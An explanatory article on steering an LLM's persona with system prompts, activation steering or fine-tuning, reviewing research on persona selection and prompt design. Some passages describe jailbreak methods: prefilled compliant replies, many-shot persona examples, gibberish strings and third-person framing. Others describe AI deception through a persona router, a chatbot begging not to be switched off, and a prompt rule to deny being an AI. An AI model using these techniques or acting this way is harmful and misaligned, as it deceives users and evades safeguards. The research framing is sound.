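# Controlling a language model's character with system prompts, compared with editing its activations or weights

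## Where a model's character comes from and where it can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, speak in a recognisable character that is courteous and keen to help. A model's persona is the character it speaks as, including its traits, values, beliefs and voice. Developers usually change the persona with a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the model has been trained to give priority. A few sentences can be enough to make the assistant speak as a pirate. Developers can also change the persona from inside the model, either by altering the numbers it computes while it runs or by training it further.

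All these methods build on what the model has already learned. The first stage of training teaches it to write as a great many characters, and later stages settle it on one.

### Predicting text means predicting people

In that first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict how a document continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training procedure adjusts the network to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A model with only this training is called a base model.

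People wrote most of the text a model is trained on, and it is hard to predict what a person will write next without some understanding of that person. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story. Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has quietly been pursuing for months. In the model's ending, he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write such a plausible ending, the model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. The same applies to continuing a forum argument or a politician's speech.

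Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, put the idea into a formula:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the conversation so far, u is the next thing someone says, and z is the hidden state of the speaker, meaning who they are and what they feel, believe and want. Read from right to left, the formula describes sampling a speaker who fits the conversation, then sampling something that speaker would say. When the conversation reveals little about the speaker, many speakers fit and the possible replies vary widely. Each further line of text rules out some of those speakers. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares the model to a performer in improvised theatre, who has no script or fixed part and whose character becomes more definite as the scene goes on.

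The formula describes human text, and a base model matches it only to the extent that pre-training has worked. It seems to have worked well. Kang and colleagues compared base models' replies with real people's replies in Reddit threads and in two collections of chats with AI systems. The base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a similarity measure where 1 means the two sets of texts are statistically indistinguishable. These scores are good evidence about a base model's output, but they can't show whether the network contains anything like a roster of speakers.

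### Post-training and the Assistant

A base model makes a poor assistant because it continues a question as it would any other text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gave the base version of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then produced scraps of web text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, described the same behavior in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, the base model GPT-3 might produce explanations of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because a random webpage that began with that request might well continue with a list of similar topics.

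Post-training is the later training that makes a base model behave as an assistant. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes an early version. Hired labelers wrote examples of good answers and ranked several of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings, then adjusted GPT-3 so that its answers would score well. Labelers preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

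Current recipes have more stages, which Lambert sorts into instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which shapes style and teaches tastes that are hard to write down; and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Much of a model's familiar manner comes from preference fine-tuning. Lambert gives the example of a user panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking it. Another says that it sounds stressful and suggests one quick run-through before resting. Both give sensible advice, but if raters keep choosing the second, the model learns a warm manner.

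Post-training gives a model a default persona, called the Assistant. Marks and colleagues use "the Assistant" to mean the character whose lines the model predicts in a dialogue between a user and an AI, and they distinguish this character from the network that generates the lines. People who call a model blunt usually mean that the character is blunt, since the same network can also generate a gentle character.

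Post-trained models have trouble dropping the Assistant's habits, though. Kang and colleagues studied conversations in which a traveller with a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating, plans a trip with a helper. When asked "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human traveller and a base model playing the traveller both replied that all was well. A post-trained model in the same role immediately said that it was in town for the day and wanted somewhere COVID-friendly with outdoor seats. Across model families, post-trained models mentioned three to seven times as many of the listed preferences per utterance as people or base models did. The prompts did little more than ask the model to simulate the user, so a fuller persona prompt might have worked better. Still, a developer who writes a system prompt for a chat model is working against a strong default that a base model doesn't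 have.

Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. One view, which Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, is that it mostly selects and refines one of the characters the base model could already write. The small scale of early post-training fits this view, since OpenAI put it at under 2% of the compute and data used for pre-training. But that share has grown since, and Lambert thinks the idea that post-training draws out what is already there fits light recipes better than those of the leading models.

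Two small experiments by Marks and colleagues indicate that the Assistant depends heavily on the layout of the text, but that some of its preferences also affect text that isn't the Assistant's. In the first, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" as bare text, without the usual chat layout. Instead of writing a poem, the model treated the sentence as part of a programmer's notebook file and filled in the rest of the file, much as a base model would. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a *user's* message in which a coin flip would decide between a pleasant probability puzzle and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. It wrote "heads", which led to the puzzle, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many variants of the test, its base model typically split about evenly.

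### What the model receives

That layout is worth seeing, since a system prompt is part of it. A chat window shows separate messages, but Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, stresses that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Before each reply, software joins all the messages into one string. Take a developer who wants a blunt, sceptical editor. With the special markers put into words, the whole input might be:

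> (system part begins) You are a blunt, sceptical editor. Name the worst fault in a text first and do not soften it. (part ends) (user part begins) Here is my first line: "Since the dawn of time, people have told stories." Any thoughts? (part ends) (assistant part begins)

The phrases in brackets stand for tokens that appeared throughout the model's post-training and rarely mean anything else. The string ends just after the marker that opens the assistant's part, so the most likely continuation is a reply. Given the first part, it would most likely be in the editor's voice, such as "Cut it. You have no evidence about the dawn of time." Hugging Face warns that if the software omits that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Each family of models has its own markers, and using the wrong ones makes the output drastically worse.

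The system prompt is text in the same stream as the user's words. It has authority because training has taught the model to give more weight to text after one marker than to text after another. OpenAI (2025) describes this ranking for its gpt-oss models. Their format has a system part, which OpenAI advises developers to leave nearly fixed, and a separate developer part for what most people mean by a system prompt. When instructions conflict, the system part takes priority over the developer part, which takes priority over the user's messages. The system part also sets the default identity, opening with a line that tells the model it is ChatGPT. A developer who wants the model to be an editor leaves that line alone and describes the editor in the developer part, so the model reads both.

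A character described in the system prompt, such as an editor, is not stored in the model. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that, by default, the service does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next, so the developer's software sends the full conversation each time. The model therefore processes the system prompt and the conversation so far again before every reply. The developer can also write earlier assistant messages by hand, so that the conversation includes replies the model never gave. This is one way to supply in-context examples, which are sample exchanges for the model to imitate.

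### Text, activations and weights

*LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) writes the probability of a response y as π_θ(y | x, c), where x is the user's question, c is the system prompt and θ is the model's weights, the stored parameters that stay the same from one conversation to the next until someone trains the model again. A developer can change the model's character in three places: c, θ and the activations, which have no symbol in the formula. Activations are the long lists of numbers that the model computes from each token, layer after layer, using its weights. The model computes them anew for every text.

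A developer can change a model's character by changing the text it is given. The editor in the example above exists because two sentences describe it, so the developer can rewrite those sentences to change the editor or delete them to remove it. After they are deleted, new conversations start with the Assistant again. In a conversation already under way, the editor's old replies are still in the text, and the model may well keep imitating them. These changes require only ordinary access to a chat model.

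Activation steering means adding a chosen vector, a list of numbers that marks a direction, to the activations while the model runs. The simplest form is x ← x + αv, where x is the activation at one layer, v is the direction and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) uses a version of this at a single layer and applies it at every token. To get the editor's bluntness, a developer could record the activations behind blunt replies and behind gentle ones, then subtract the gentle average from the blunt average. The result is a persona vector, a direction that corresponds to a character trait. Adding it should make the model blunter without a written instruction. Scepticism would probably need its own vector, and neither vector would carry a specific rule such as naming the worst fault first. The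 developer also needs access to the model's internals, which the usual chat interfaces don't give.

**Fine-tuning** is further training that changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones. The developer would collect many exchanges in which the editor answers in character, and train the model until it gives such answers without a system prompt. Fine-tuning that aims to make a described character the model's default is called character training. *Open Character Training* (2025) does this for eleven personas. Its method starts from a hand-written description of the character, trains on pairs of better and worse replies, and then trains on reflective text that the model has written itself. After fine-tuning, the model answers as the editor in every conversation, including one where a user wants comfort after a funeral. To undo this, the developer has to restore a saved copy of the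 old weights, or remove the added ones if they were kept separate.

Steering and fine-tuning both act inside the model, but steering doesn't change the stored weights, so once it is switched off, the next text runs through exactly the same network as before. Fine-tuning can't be switched off this way unless its changes are in a removable add-on, and the training may have altered behaviour that nobody thought to check.

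Anyone giving a model a character needs to know which of these routes produces one that is deep, stable, contained and easy to reverse. Persona depth is how firmly the model keeps to the persona when a user questions it or tells it to drop the act; a model that only gives the editor's name has very little. A stable persona resists persona drift, which is gradual or sudden movement away from the intended character. A contained change affects only the intended trait, such as making the editor blunt without altering the model's arithmetic or honesty. Direct comparisons of the three routes are harder to interpret than they seem. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) covers prompting, steering and fine-tuning across 50 behaviours, with 1,000 test prompts for each. But it relied mainly on the small model Llama 3.1 8B for steering and fine-tuning, and used GPT-4, a far more capable model, as its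 baseline for prompting. If prompting outperforms the other two in a design like that, some of the difference may be due to GPT-4's greater capability.

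## How a system prompt brings out a character

The system prompt for the blunt, sceptical editor works by changing which continuations are likely. Statisticians call this conditioning. P(X) is the probability a model gives to a text X with nothing before it, and P(X | C) is the probability it gives to X after a context C. A developer who writes a system prompt chooses part of C.

The rest of C is the conversation so far, and the model's own words in it are also evidence about who is speaking. Marks and colleagues describe how people commonly get harmful answers from a chat model by starting its reply for it with something like "Sure, I'm happy to help you". Speakers who begin that way generally go on to help, so the model often does too, even without a new instruction.

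### Fourteen conversations and a base model

Conditioning is easiest to see in a base model, which has not been trained to follow instructions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues wanted an assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless, and they tried the simplest method first. Two of them wrote fourteen fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in all, between a person and an AI that is always polite, helpful and accurate. They put this text before the user's first message and let the model continue. Because the text so far showed a good assistant, the most likely continuation was another good assistant's reply. This gave them a rudimentary assistant with no further training.

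The fourteen conversations include no examples of the AI refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. Yet the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the prompt raised their scores on the harm questions in a test of about 200 paired answers. A plausible explanation is that the examples brought out a courteous, careful character, and that such a character would also refuse to help build a bomb. If so, a short prompt can work because the developer names a few traits and the model fills in others that usually go with them, which may include traits nobody asked for.

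The prompt worked better on larger models when Askell and colleagues tested it on sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Its fourteen sample conversations made small models worse at two sets of Python programming problems, apparently by confusing them, but made the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models better. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text than small ones, but the prompt seemed to reverse this trend. Human raters liked the models less when the prompt contained only one sample conversation.

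These results are modest, and they come from a test that Askell and colleagues wrote themselves. The models did best on its honesty questions, which the researchers found ironic because the same models clearly made things up in conversation. The researchers also saw a limit to prompting, because a prompted model imitates a speaker who seems honest, and that speaker may imply that it can book a flight when the model has no way to do so.

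Training on the same fourteen conversations would have had a different effect, as a toy experiment by Askell and colleagues shows. A language model given the numbers from 1 to 63 as context assigns a very high probability to 64 coming next. A model fine-tuned on that list doesn't assign a high probability to its next text starting with 64, though it will continue the count if a prompt begins one. Fine-tuning makes texts like the list more probable in general, whereas a prompt makes the model continue from partway through one. To get the prompt's effect into the weights, Askell and colleagues trained a copy of the model, without the prompt, to match the probabilities that the original gave with it. Human raters chose the model with the prompt over the trained copy about 53% of the time.

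### How the evidence adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this picture into a formula that predicts how much evidence a persona needs. The formula assumes, as a simplification, that the model either speaks as the target persona or doesn't. Odds compare the two cases, so a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds after a piece of evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the persona is speaking than if it isn't. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the persona's log-odds are a starting value plus whatever the evidence adds. Log-odds of zero mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean the persona is less likely than not.

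The starting value is b. For a persona that post-training has suppressed, b is well below zero. The evidence comes from N in-context examples, each showing the assistant answering as the persona would. If every example counted in full, the evidence would grow in proportion to N. Earlier studies had found that models get less out of each further example, following a power law, so Bigelow and colleagues write the total as γN^(1−α). Here γ is the weight of the examples and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns diminish. Activation steering adds one more term, a·m, where m is the steering strength and a is how strongly the model responds to that vector. The steering vector is the same whatever the text says, so they treat steering as a shift in the starting value. Altogether:

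log-odds of the persona = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

probability of the persona = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

As a made-up example, let b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2, so that N examples add √N to the log-odds. With no steering, sixteen examples add 4, which brings the log-odds to −2 and the probability to 12%. Thirty-six examples add 6, which cancels the starting value of −6 and brings the probability to 50%. The table gives the probability of the persona at three steering strengths.

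| In-context examples | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.25% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |

The halfway point is where the log-odds equal zero. Solving for N gives N* = (−(a·m + b)/γ)^(1/(1−α)), which in this example is (6 − 2m)². Steering towards the persona with m = 1 lowers the halfway point from 36 examples to 16, and steering away with m = −1 raises it to 64.

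The middle column also shows why a persona can seem to appear suddenly. The first sixteen examples raise the probability by about 12 percentage points and the next twenty raise it by 38, even though each later example adds less evidence. Someone who tried four examples would see almost no effect (about 2%) and might well conclude that the method doesn't work. This is also a safety problem, because a user who keeps adding examples of an unwanted persona may have little success at first and then succeed quickly.

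To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues used questionnaires for five personas that chat models normally avoid: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each questionnaire has 1,000 items asking whether the model would say a given statement, and the persona's answer is "yes" for half of them. The researchers gave the model up to 128 items answered as the persona would, followed by a new item, and measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer. They averaged each result over 100 random sets of examples. Their main model was the post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the formula's four constants separately for each questionnaire, leaving out some steering strengths. The formula's predictions for those strengths correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98.

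That figure slightly overstates how well the formula predicts. Many of the left-out strengths were close to strengths used in the fit, and averaging had already smoothed the data, so much of the test only required interpolating between nearby points. The formula's results elsewhere are stronger evidence. It did about as well on three other models, and on a task with no persona, where the model had to learn scrambled labels for financial news (r = 0.96). One of the three models was the 70-billion-parameter Llama, which began to match the persona after only a few examples. For traits that models already show readily, such as an interest in science, the correlation fell to 0.87.

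The formula fails under very strong steering, where the answers approach random chance no matter how many examples the prompt contains. Steering had no clear effect on one small model, phi-4-mini. Answering "yes" to a narcissist's statements is also limited evidence of a character. These experiments show when a model starts to answer as a persona would, but not whether it would keep up the persona under questioning.

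### From examples to a one-line instruction

Most system prompts, such as "You are a blunt, sceptical editor", describe a character instead of demonstrating it with sample exchanges. Bigelow and colleagues didn't test prompts of this kind, so applying their account to such prompts is an inference.

In ordinary text, a description of a speaker usually comes before speech that fits it, so one line of description could give a model as much evidence about a character as many examples. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which found that system prompts and in-context examples both strengthen or weaken the same persona vectors, which are directions in the model's activations that correspond to character traits. If descriptions and examples move the activations in the same direction, they probably work in a similar way.

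But a chat model has also been trained extensively to follow instructions. It may write as the editor because the text suggests that an editor is speaking, or because the Assistant is following a request to act like one. The first few replies could look identical, but the difference could matter later, since an Assistant playing a part has its own character to return to when a user tells it to stop pretending. Both processes probably occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the wording. The base models in Askell and colleagues' study relied almost entirely on the first.

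If the account does carry over, a few words should be enough to bring out a persona close to the Assistant, while one that post-training has suppressed should need far more text, probably with examples. In-character replies should strengthen the persona as they accumulate in the conversation. Out-of-character replies, which real conversations usually also contain, should weaken it, but the formula hasn't been tested on them, because every example that Bigelow and colleagues used matched the persona.

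### What the text brings out

So far, "persona" has meant a pattern in the model's replies. Researchers have tried to describe more precisely what a prompt brings out, and their descriptions lead to different predictions about how a prompted model will behave.

The pseudonymous writer janus gave an influential early answer in "Simulators", an essay published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. It describes the model as a simulator and the characters as things it simulates. Scott Alexander, in *Janus' Simulators*, retells a story from the essay. A user asked a model a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the same question and got a clever one. The model could have given the clever answer the first time, but the first wording hadn't called for a clever speaker. This is only an anecdote, but it is relevant to persona prompts because the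 character in a prompt can affect how good the answers are as well as how they sound. In Alexander's summary, training a model against bad characters makes it simulate good ones, and ChatGPT-style training leaves it simulating a single character, the helpful Assistant.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* uses the language of acting to describe much the same thing. If the model is playing a role, people can say that the character believes something or has lied without attributing to the network human qualities it lacks. The paper applies this to apparent deception and self-awareness. On this reading, when a chatbot begs a user not to switch it off, the model is playing a character who would beg.

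Another pseudonymous writer, nostalgebraist, argued in the essay "the void" that developers had left the Assistant role badly underspecified. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* (2026) compares this to giving an actor half a page about a part and asking them to improvise. The model has to fill in what is missing. According to *The Artificial Self* (2026), a long essay on identity in AI systems, early chat models drew on human defaults, on AIs in fiction and, over time, on text from earlier chatbots. That chatbot text helps explain why later models from other companies sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT.

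Marks and colleagues give examples of what fills the gap. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The researchers also started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with an unfinished sentence about not revealing its secret goal, and the model completed it by naming paperclips as the goal, the stock example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded either answer. A persona written by a developer has similar gaps. The prompt for the blunt editor doesn't specify whether the editor is human, so if a user asks where the editor went to school, the model may make something up.

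According to the persona selection model, introduced in the previous section, post-training makes some versions of the Assistant more likely than others, and the context then narrows the range further in each conversation. On the plain simulator view, by contrast, a prompt could call up any character about as easily as the Assistant.

Some evidence for this view comes from inside the networks. Researchers have found internal features that are active when a model reads about people being sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic, and amplifying those features gives the Assistant the same trait. On a map of persona space, described in the section on drift, the Assistant is near helpful human professionals. The view would also explain emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes the whole character worse. These findings fit the view well, but most were known before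 Marks and colleagues proposed it. A flexible theory can usually be made to fit known results, so successful predictions of new ones would be more convincing.

### Is anything behind the character?

Even a developer who knew everything about the Assistant or the editor, including its beliefs and aims, might not be able to predict everything the system does. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views on whether this could happen. The views differ over agency, which roughly means having goals and choosing actions to reach them.

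At one extreme, people in AI picture the network as a shoggoth, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask, which it could take off. At the other extreme, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine with no aims at all, and any goals belong to the characters running on it. If the shoggoth view is right, a developer learns much less from testing the persona than it seems, because good behaviour in character doesn't predict how the network would behave without the mask.

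Marks and colleagues also describe positions in between. In one, training builds a simple router that picks which persona speaks. Suppose a network can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or to write as Alice and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system as a whole still deceives its users. Interviewing each persona separately would never reveal this. There could also be an actor with a private agenda who plays the Assistant, or the model might be writing a story about an assistant who starts out helpful and turns bad in a later chapter.

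The evidence rules out little except the extremes. Without the chat layout, a post-trained model mostly continues text as a base model would, as with the cat poem request described earlier, and it's hard to see how a hidden agent with steady goals would behave that way. But in the coin-flip test, the Assistant's preferences affected a user's message, which shouldn't happen in a pure simulation engine. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changes the subject every time it continues a plain numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, even though the text contains no assistant. So post-training affects more than the Assistant's lines, though Marks and colleagues don't think these observations settle how much more.

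One argument for expecting most of a language model's agency to belong to personas is that a pre-trained network can already simulate people pursuing goals. Reusing that ability is an easier way to do well in post-training than developing a new kind of agent, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into arms, wings and flippers. However, networks that started from random weights have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't need a persona. The argument therefore becomes weaker as a language model is trained with more reinforcement learning.

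*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) accepts the persona selection model as roughly true for now but calls it incomplete. Current models often write out long reasoning before they answer. In the simplest form of this reasoning, the model produces an answer, writes "wait", produces a different one, and after a few rounds picks the best. The parts of the network that prevent repetition and compare the candidates have nothing to do with any character. The persona can affect only which answers come up and which one the model picks. In the essay's example, a robot running on Claude is trying to make coffee and a baby is in its way. A friendly character won't think of kicking the baby aside, and would reject the idea if it did come up.

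In that example, the persona still decides everything a bystander would care about. The essay's main concern is a later stage, when heavy training has made the search far more powerful and the language model has to judge situations that no character in its training text ever faced. It includes no experiment on this. Marks and colleagues reported no impression that their model had become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they didn't measure this.

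### Behaviour that doesn't look like a person's

Chat models sometimes write things that are hard to explain as the behaviour of any human-like character. They have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, despite being able to do much harder mathematics. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it agreed in its private reasoning, began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, then corrected itself and apologised. Researchers have found near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Chatbots asked to repeat one word many times can eventually produce text that resembles their training data.

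Marks and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the network playing the Assistant poorly. The Assistant may get a fact wrong because the network doesn't know it, just as a character in a novel may get the boiling point of water wrong because the author doesn't know it. Contradictory instructions may make the performance incoherent, and gibberish strings may impair the network's ability to play the character. In the repeated-word case, they accept that the Assistant has broken down altogether and the network has gone back to writing plain text.

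Each of these explanations is believable on its own, but "the model was trying to play the character and failed" could explain away almost any behavior. Marks and colleagues say that text serving a purpose other than portraying the character would count against these explanations, as when an author hides coded messages in the dialogue. None of the oddities above looks like that. A strange reply from the editor may reflect a limit of the underlying network, in which case rewording the character description probably won't fix it.

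### Playing a part or having a self

Other critics think the theatre comparison gets the Assistant wrong. The philosopher David Chalmers argued on Twitter in 2026 that Claude "realizes" the Assistant rather than role-playing it, meaning that the Assistant actually exists in the running system. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes the thing users talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, tied to the thread of a conversation rather than to the model in the abstract or any particular piece of hardware. Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers behind the persona selection model, replied with a transcript in which the model writes the lines of John F. Kennedy and gives 1917 as Kennedy's year of birth. He suggested that it would be odd to say the model realizes Kennedy, and asked why the Assistant should be different if the model is only playing Kennedy.

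*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* argues that a model playing Kennedy gets different feedback from the world than a model playing the Assistant. The real Kennedy could phone his wife or sign a cheque, but a simulated one will soon find that he can't. He will also notice that he is fluent in every common programming language. The Assistant is a mostly accurate description of what is producing the text, and users, code interpreters and memory files all behave as an AI assistant would expect. So a system that keeps getting feedback from the world should drift towards accurate descriptions of itself. Developers can still freely choose traits that this feedback doesn't test, such as a name or a sense of humour.

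*The Artificial Self* makes a related objection to the idea of selection. People work out who they are partly from what they have done and from thinking about it, and the essay questions whether this amounts to narrowing down a fixed list of possible personalities. It says AI systems will probably work out who they are this way too, as they get more room to reflect. It also reports that telling a model what to count as itself, such as a single conversation or a whole family of models, can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. The sentence in a system prompt that tells a model what it is may therefore matter more than the prompt's author thinks.

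Both essays rely on arguments about how models should be expected to develop, and the decisive experiment would be expensive. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* proposes telling a model that it is Kennedy, training it heavily on programming tasks, and checking whether it still models itself as a president in the 1960s. The essay predicts that it wouldn't. If that's right, some personas will be easier to maintain than others for reasons unrelated to the quality of the prompt. For example, formatting a spreadsheet contradicts the description of a 1950s newspaperman but not that of an editor who is openly an AI.

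## Writing a persona prompt: choices and costs

A persona prompt can name a character the model already knows, list traits, state values, give rules or include sample dialogue. Most working prompts mix several of these. Researchers have rarely compared them directly, so the case for each rests partly on reasoning about how models work. There is much more evidence on how a persona affects the model's answers, and some of it favors leaving things out of the prompt.

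### Ways to describe a character

Naming a known character is the shortest method. Given "You are Sherlock Holmes", the model draws the rest from the stories, films and fan fiction in its pre-training text. It may also pick up traits the developer didn't want, such as Holmes's Victorian manners or cocaine use. A name works less well when the training text contains little about the character. *RoleLLM* (2023), an early project on role-playing, supplemented names with descriptions and with catchphrases, which it collected by asking a model.

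Listing traits works well for a character nobody has written about, but the model will add other traits that usually go with those listed. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) measured one such link in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote 275 personas and had 13 small open-weight models rate how agreeable each one was. The models then responded in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable personas agreed with the user more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. A developer who asks for a kind character may therefore get one that agrees with users too readily.

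Most personas agreed less often than the same model did as a generic assistant. On a scale where 1 means agreeing every time, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.36 with no persona and averaged 0.05 in character. Some of that drop may come from the keyword-based scoring, which could miss agreement phrased in a character's own words.

A persona prompt can give reasons for the character's values, as in "be blunt, because a fault you leave in will drive readers away". The model can then apply the reason in situations the developer didn't foresee. AI companies use the same idea when they train models on written constitutions, which a later section covers, but there is little direct evidence that it works in prompts.

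Rules rely on the model having been trained to follow instructions. The template in *Persistent Personas?* (2025) gives a role and a description, then four numbered rules, one of which tells the model never to reveal that it is an AI, even if asked directly. Unlike a bare adjective, a rule can also specify when a trait applies. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tested eight prompts with different kinds and amounts of warmth. On GPT-4o-mini, a prompt that asked for warmth everywhere cut trivia accuracy from 73% to 62%. A prompt that asked for warmth with emotional content and directness with facts gave the best trivia score of the eight, and it kept accuracy on school maths within about one percentage point of the 91.5% baseline.

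The same prompts had different effects on Llama 3.1 8B. Blanket warmth *raised* its maths score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the longer prompt led it to reason step by step. But it lowered the model's medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. A rule that works on one model therefore needs to be tested again before it is used on another.

Sample dialogue gives the model a text to continue. Askell and colleagues used fourteen conversations this way. Examples convey rhythm and length better than adjectives, but they take up space in the prompt, and the model may copy features the developer didn't intend, such as always replying in three sentences. Personascope, which the next section covers, compares examples with instructions directly.

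### Person, length and placement

Most persona prompts use the second person, and *RoleLLM* converted third-person character descriptions into it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), which studies demographic personas, distinguishes this direct form ("You are a Hispanic woman") from a third-person form ("Think of a Hispanic woman") and an interview form, in which the persona has already answered a question about itself in the first person. The direct form is an instruction, while the interview is closer to sample dialogue because the model continues from words the character has already spoken.

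A persona prompt written in the third person asks the model to predict what somebody else would do, which can get around the Assistant's reluctance to play unpleasant characters. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025), a model prompted with a psychopathic profile rejected a dubious claim every time when the prompt addressed it as "you", citing a lack of evidence. It agreed with the claim every time when the prompt instead described a hypothetical user with the same traits. Informal checks found little difference for personas that the model already played coherently. A chatbot has to speak as its character, so the second person remains the sensible default for the editor.

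Longer persona descriptions strengthen the character but reduce accuracy more. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested twelve personas at three lengths, from about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician") to about 150. The longest "safety monitor" persona raised a model's refusal rate on jailbreak attempts from 53.2% to 70.9%, about twice the gain from the five-token version. That test had only 79 prompts, so the larger gain amounts to 14 more refusals. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest.

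The persona can go in the system prompt or in the user's message. It usually goes in the system prompt because that has priority, and a later section covers how well that priority holds. Hu and colleagues found that the system prompt worked better on Llama 3.1 8B, which responds strongly to system prompts, but that placement made almost no difference on Qwen2.5 7B and Mixtral.

### Expert personas and accuracy

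Many prompts begin by calling the model an expert, in the hope of getting more accurate answers. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested this in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, using 162 roles, four families of models and 2,410 factual questions. Adding a role did not improve accuracy overall, and the effect of any particular role looked largely random.

*Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that personas could also make models reason worse. It tested four models with 19 personas, including demographic ones, on 24 datasets, and performance dropped when the persona belonged to certain social groups. The models sometimes declined to answer, but they also got more questions wrong, which a developer would notice only by comparing scores. Simple changes to the prompt did not fix the problem.

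Later results are more favorable for expert personas, but not for irrelevant details in a persona. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas did no significant harm in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. The gains were small, and making the expertise one step more specific, such as from mathematics to real analysis, added about 0.8 percentage points.

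Irrelevant details did more damage. Luz de Araujo and colleagues added lines such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green", and in the worst case accuracy fell by almost 30 points. Their measure takes the worst result from twelve names or six colours, so it overstates the effect of a typical name or colour. But irrelevant details also lowered performance on average, and larger models were no more robust. Telling the model to ignore such details helped only models with 70 billion parameters or more.

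The results of Hu and colleagues look much worse for expert personas. In one of their comparisons, matched expert personas cut Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU score from 68.4% to 46.3%. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested the same model and found no drop that large across their tasks. The difference may be due to method. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used one-line personas and had the model write out its answer, while Hu and colleagues used longer personas and compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D. On social science questions, Hu and colleagues' Llama with a persona scored 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had only lost some knowledge of social science should still do about as well as chance, so the persona probably disrupted how the model picks a letter.

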